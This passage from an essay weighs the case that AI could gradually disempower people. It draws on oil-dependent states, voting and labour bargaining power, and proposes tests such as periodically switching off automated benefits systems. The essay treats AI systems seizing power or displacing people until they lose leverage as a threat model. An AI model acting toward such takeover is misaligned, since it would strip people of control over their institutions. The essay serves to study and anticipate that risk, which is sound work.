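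Bales's analysis concerns AI systems that seize power, and it deliberately leaves gradual routes aside. He does mention that many systems with modest goals might together leave humanity with little influence even if none of them aimed at it, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. In their scenario, competition between companies and states drives the loss of influence, so no system needs vast goals, but AI does have to replace people in almost every role. The trade Bales discusses protects people only while they have something to sell.

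*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stopped when a strike could still halt 40 units of revenue, the government in the example would still have reason to concede. AI has improved very quickly over the past two years, so nobody should count on progress stopping. But AI could do most office work without being able to do nearly all work, because care and construction might take much longer to automate.

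Another objection is that states already look after people whose work they don't need. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, and the town supports disabled residents who may never work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote, and that workers protect pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. The disabled claimant also benefits from the bargaining power of neighbours who might one day need the same help. We don't know how well she would do if her neighbours had no bargaining power either. Still, many people support disability payments because they think them right, and that support could continue even after people lost their bargaining power.

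Countries that depend on oil are the nearest thing to a test. Political scientists call them rentier states because their governments get their money from resource rents and need little tax from citizens. Kuwait charges its citizens no income tax and gives them free health care and schooling. In May 2024 its emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, without ending those benefits. Norway also grew rich on oil, but it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. It already had strong unions and decades of free elections when it found the oil in 1969.

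Wider comparisons disagree about whether resource wealth hinders democracy. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Michael Ross found that since about 1980, autocracies with a lot of oil have been less likely to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make them less democratic. Norway's experience suggests that people who firmly control their government before the oil money arrives have a good chance of keeping that control, which would be encouraging for today's democracies. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its police and hospitals, so it is only a partial test.

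Kuwait also shows that a state can need workers without giving them a say. Foreigners do most of the work there, but they can't vote. Ancient Athens likewise depended on enslaved people, who had no vote. A state's need for workers gives them a say only if they can refuse to work without being deported or beaten, so the first step of Kulveit's argument holds best where people already have some rights.

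Finally, citizens can use AI too. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders imagine an assistant that votes on a citizen's behalf, rather like Hidalgo's bots. They think such tools could make government more responsive, as long as people don't lose their democratic instincts by relying on them. Less ambitious uses are already possible. For example, a residents' group can have a model read the council's 300-page contract with its software supplier and find the clause that makes leaving so expensive.

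This would help people use the powers they have. A better-informed electorate could vote out a council that was about to lay off its last caseworkers. It would help much less against a government that had stopped caring about elections, because even a perfectly organised strike would threaten only 10 units of revenue. These tools therefore help citizens most while governments still depend on their citizens.

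### Little influence and no way back

People with little influence may still be able to gain more. Most people in history have had almost no say in how their country was run, but many of their descendants gained one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when humanity has lost both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. Even very extensive delegation doesn't meet this definition if people keep the right to decide, have an alternative to the AI, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement.

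By this standard, a people could be worse off under a government that held honest elections than under Mill's despot. The despot's subjects have no say, but he will die, his heirs may quarrel, and he needs soldiers who have families among his subjects. If machines produced the elected government's revenue and staffed its police, and nobody else could run the water supply, voters might still get most of what they asked for. But the first time they voted for something the government didn't want to give, they would be relying on it to obey the result.

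The claim that people would lose their bargaining power permanently is the least supported part of the case for gradual disempowerment. Nobody can observe permanence, and every way of regaining that power would have to be blocked. Governments might still split, machines might fail, and a country that had kept its people involved might help its neighbours. But automation could block several of these routes at once, because the same systems might produce the wealth, police the streets and filter the news. It seems that people could lose a great deal of bargaining power, and no one knows how likely they would be to regain it.

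People can check some of this while they can still act on it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, separately from labour and capital, and how many major company decisions AI makes. A town could run a more direct test by switching off its automated benefits system for one week a year and having people decide that week's claims. With 10,000 claims a year, they would face about 190. If they managed 150, the council could still take the work back and estimate the cost of doing so. If they managed only 20, the council would know it could no longer take the work back, and it would be better to learn this before all the former caseworkers had reached retirement age.
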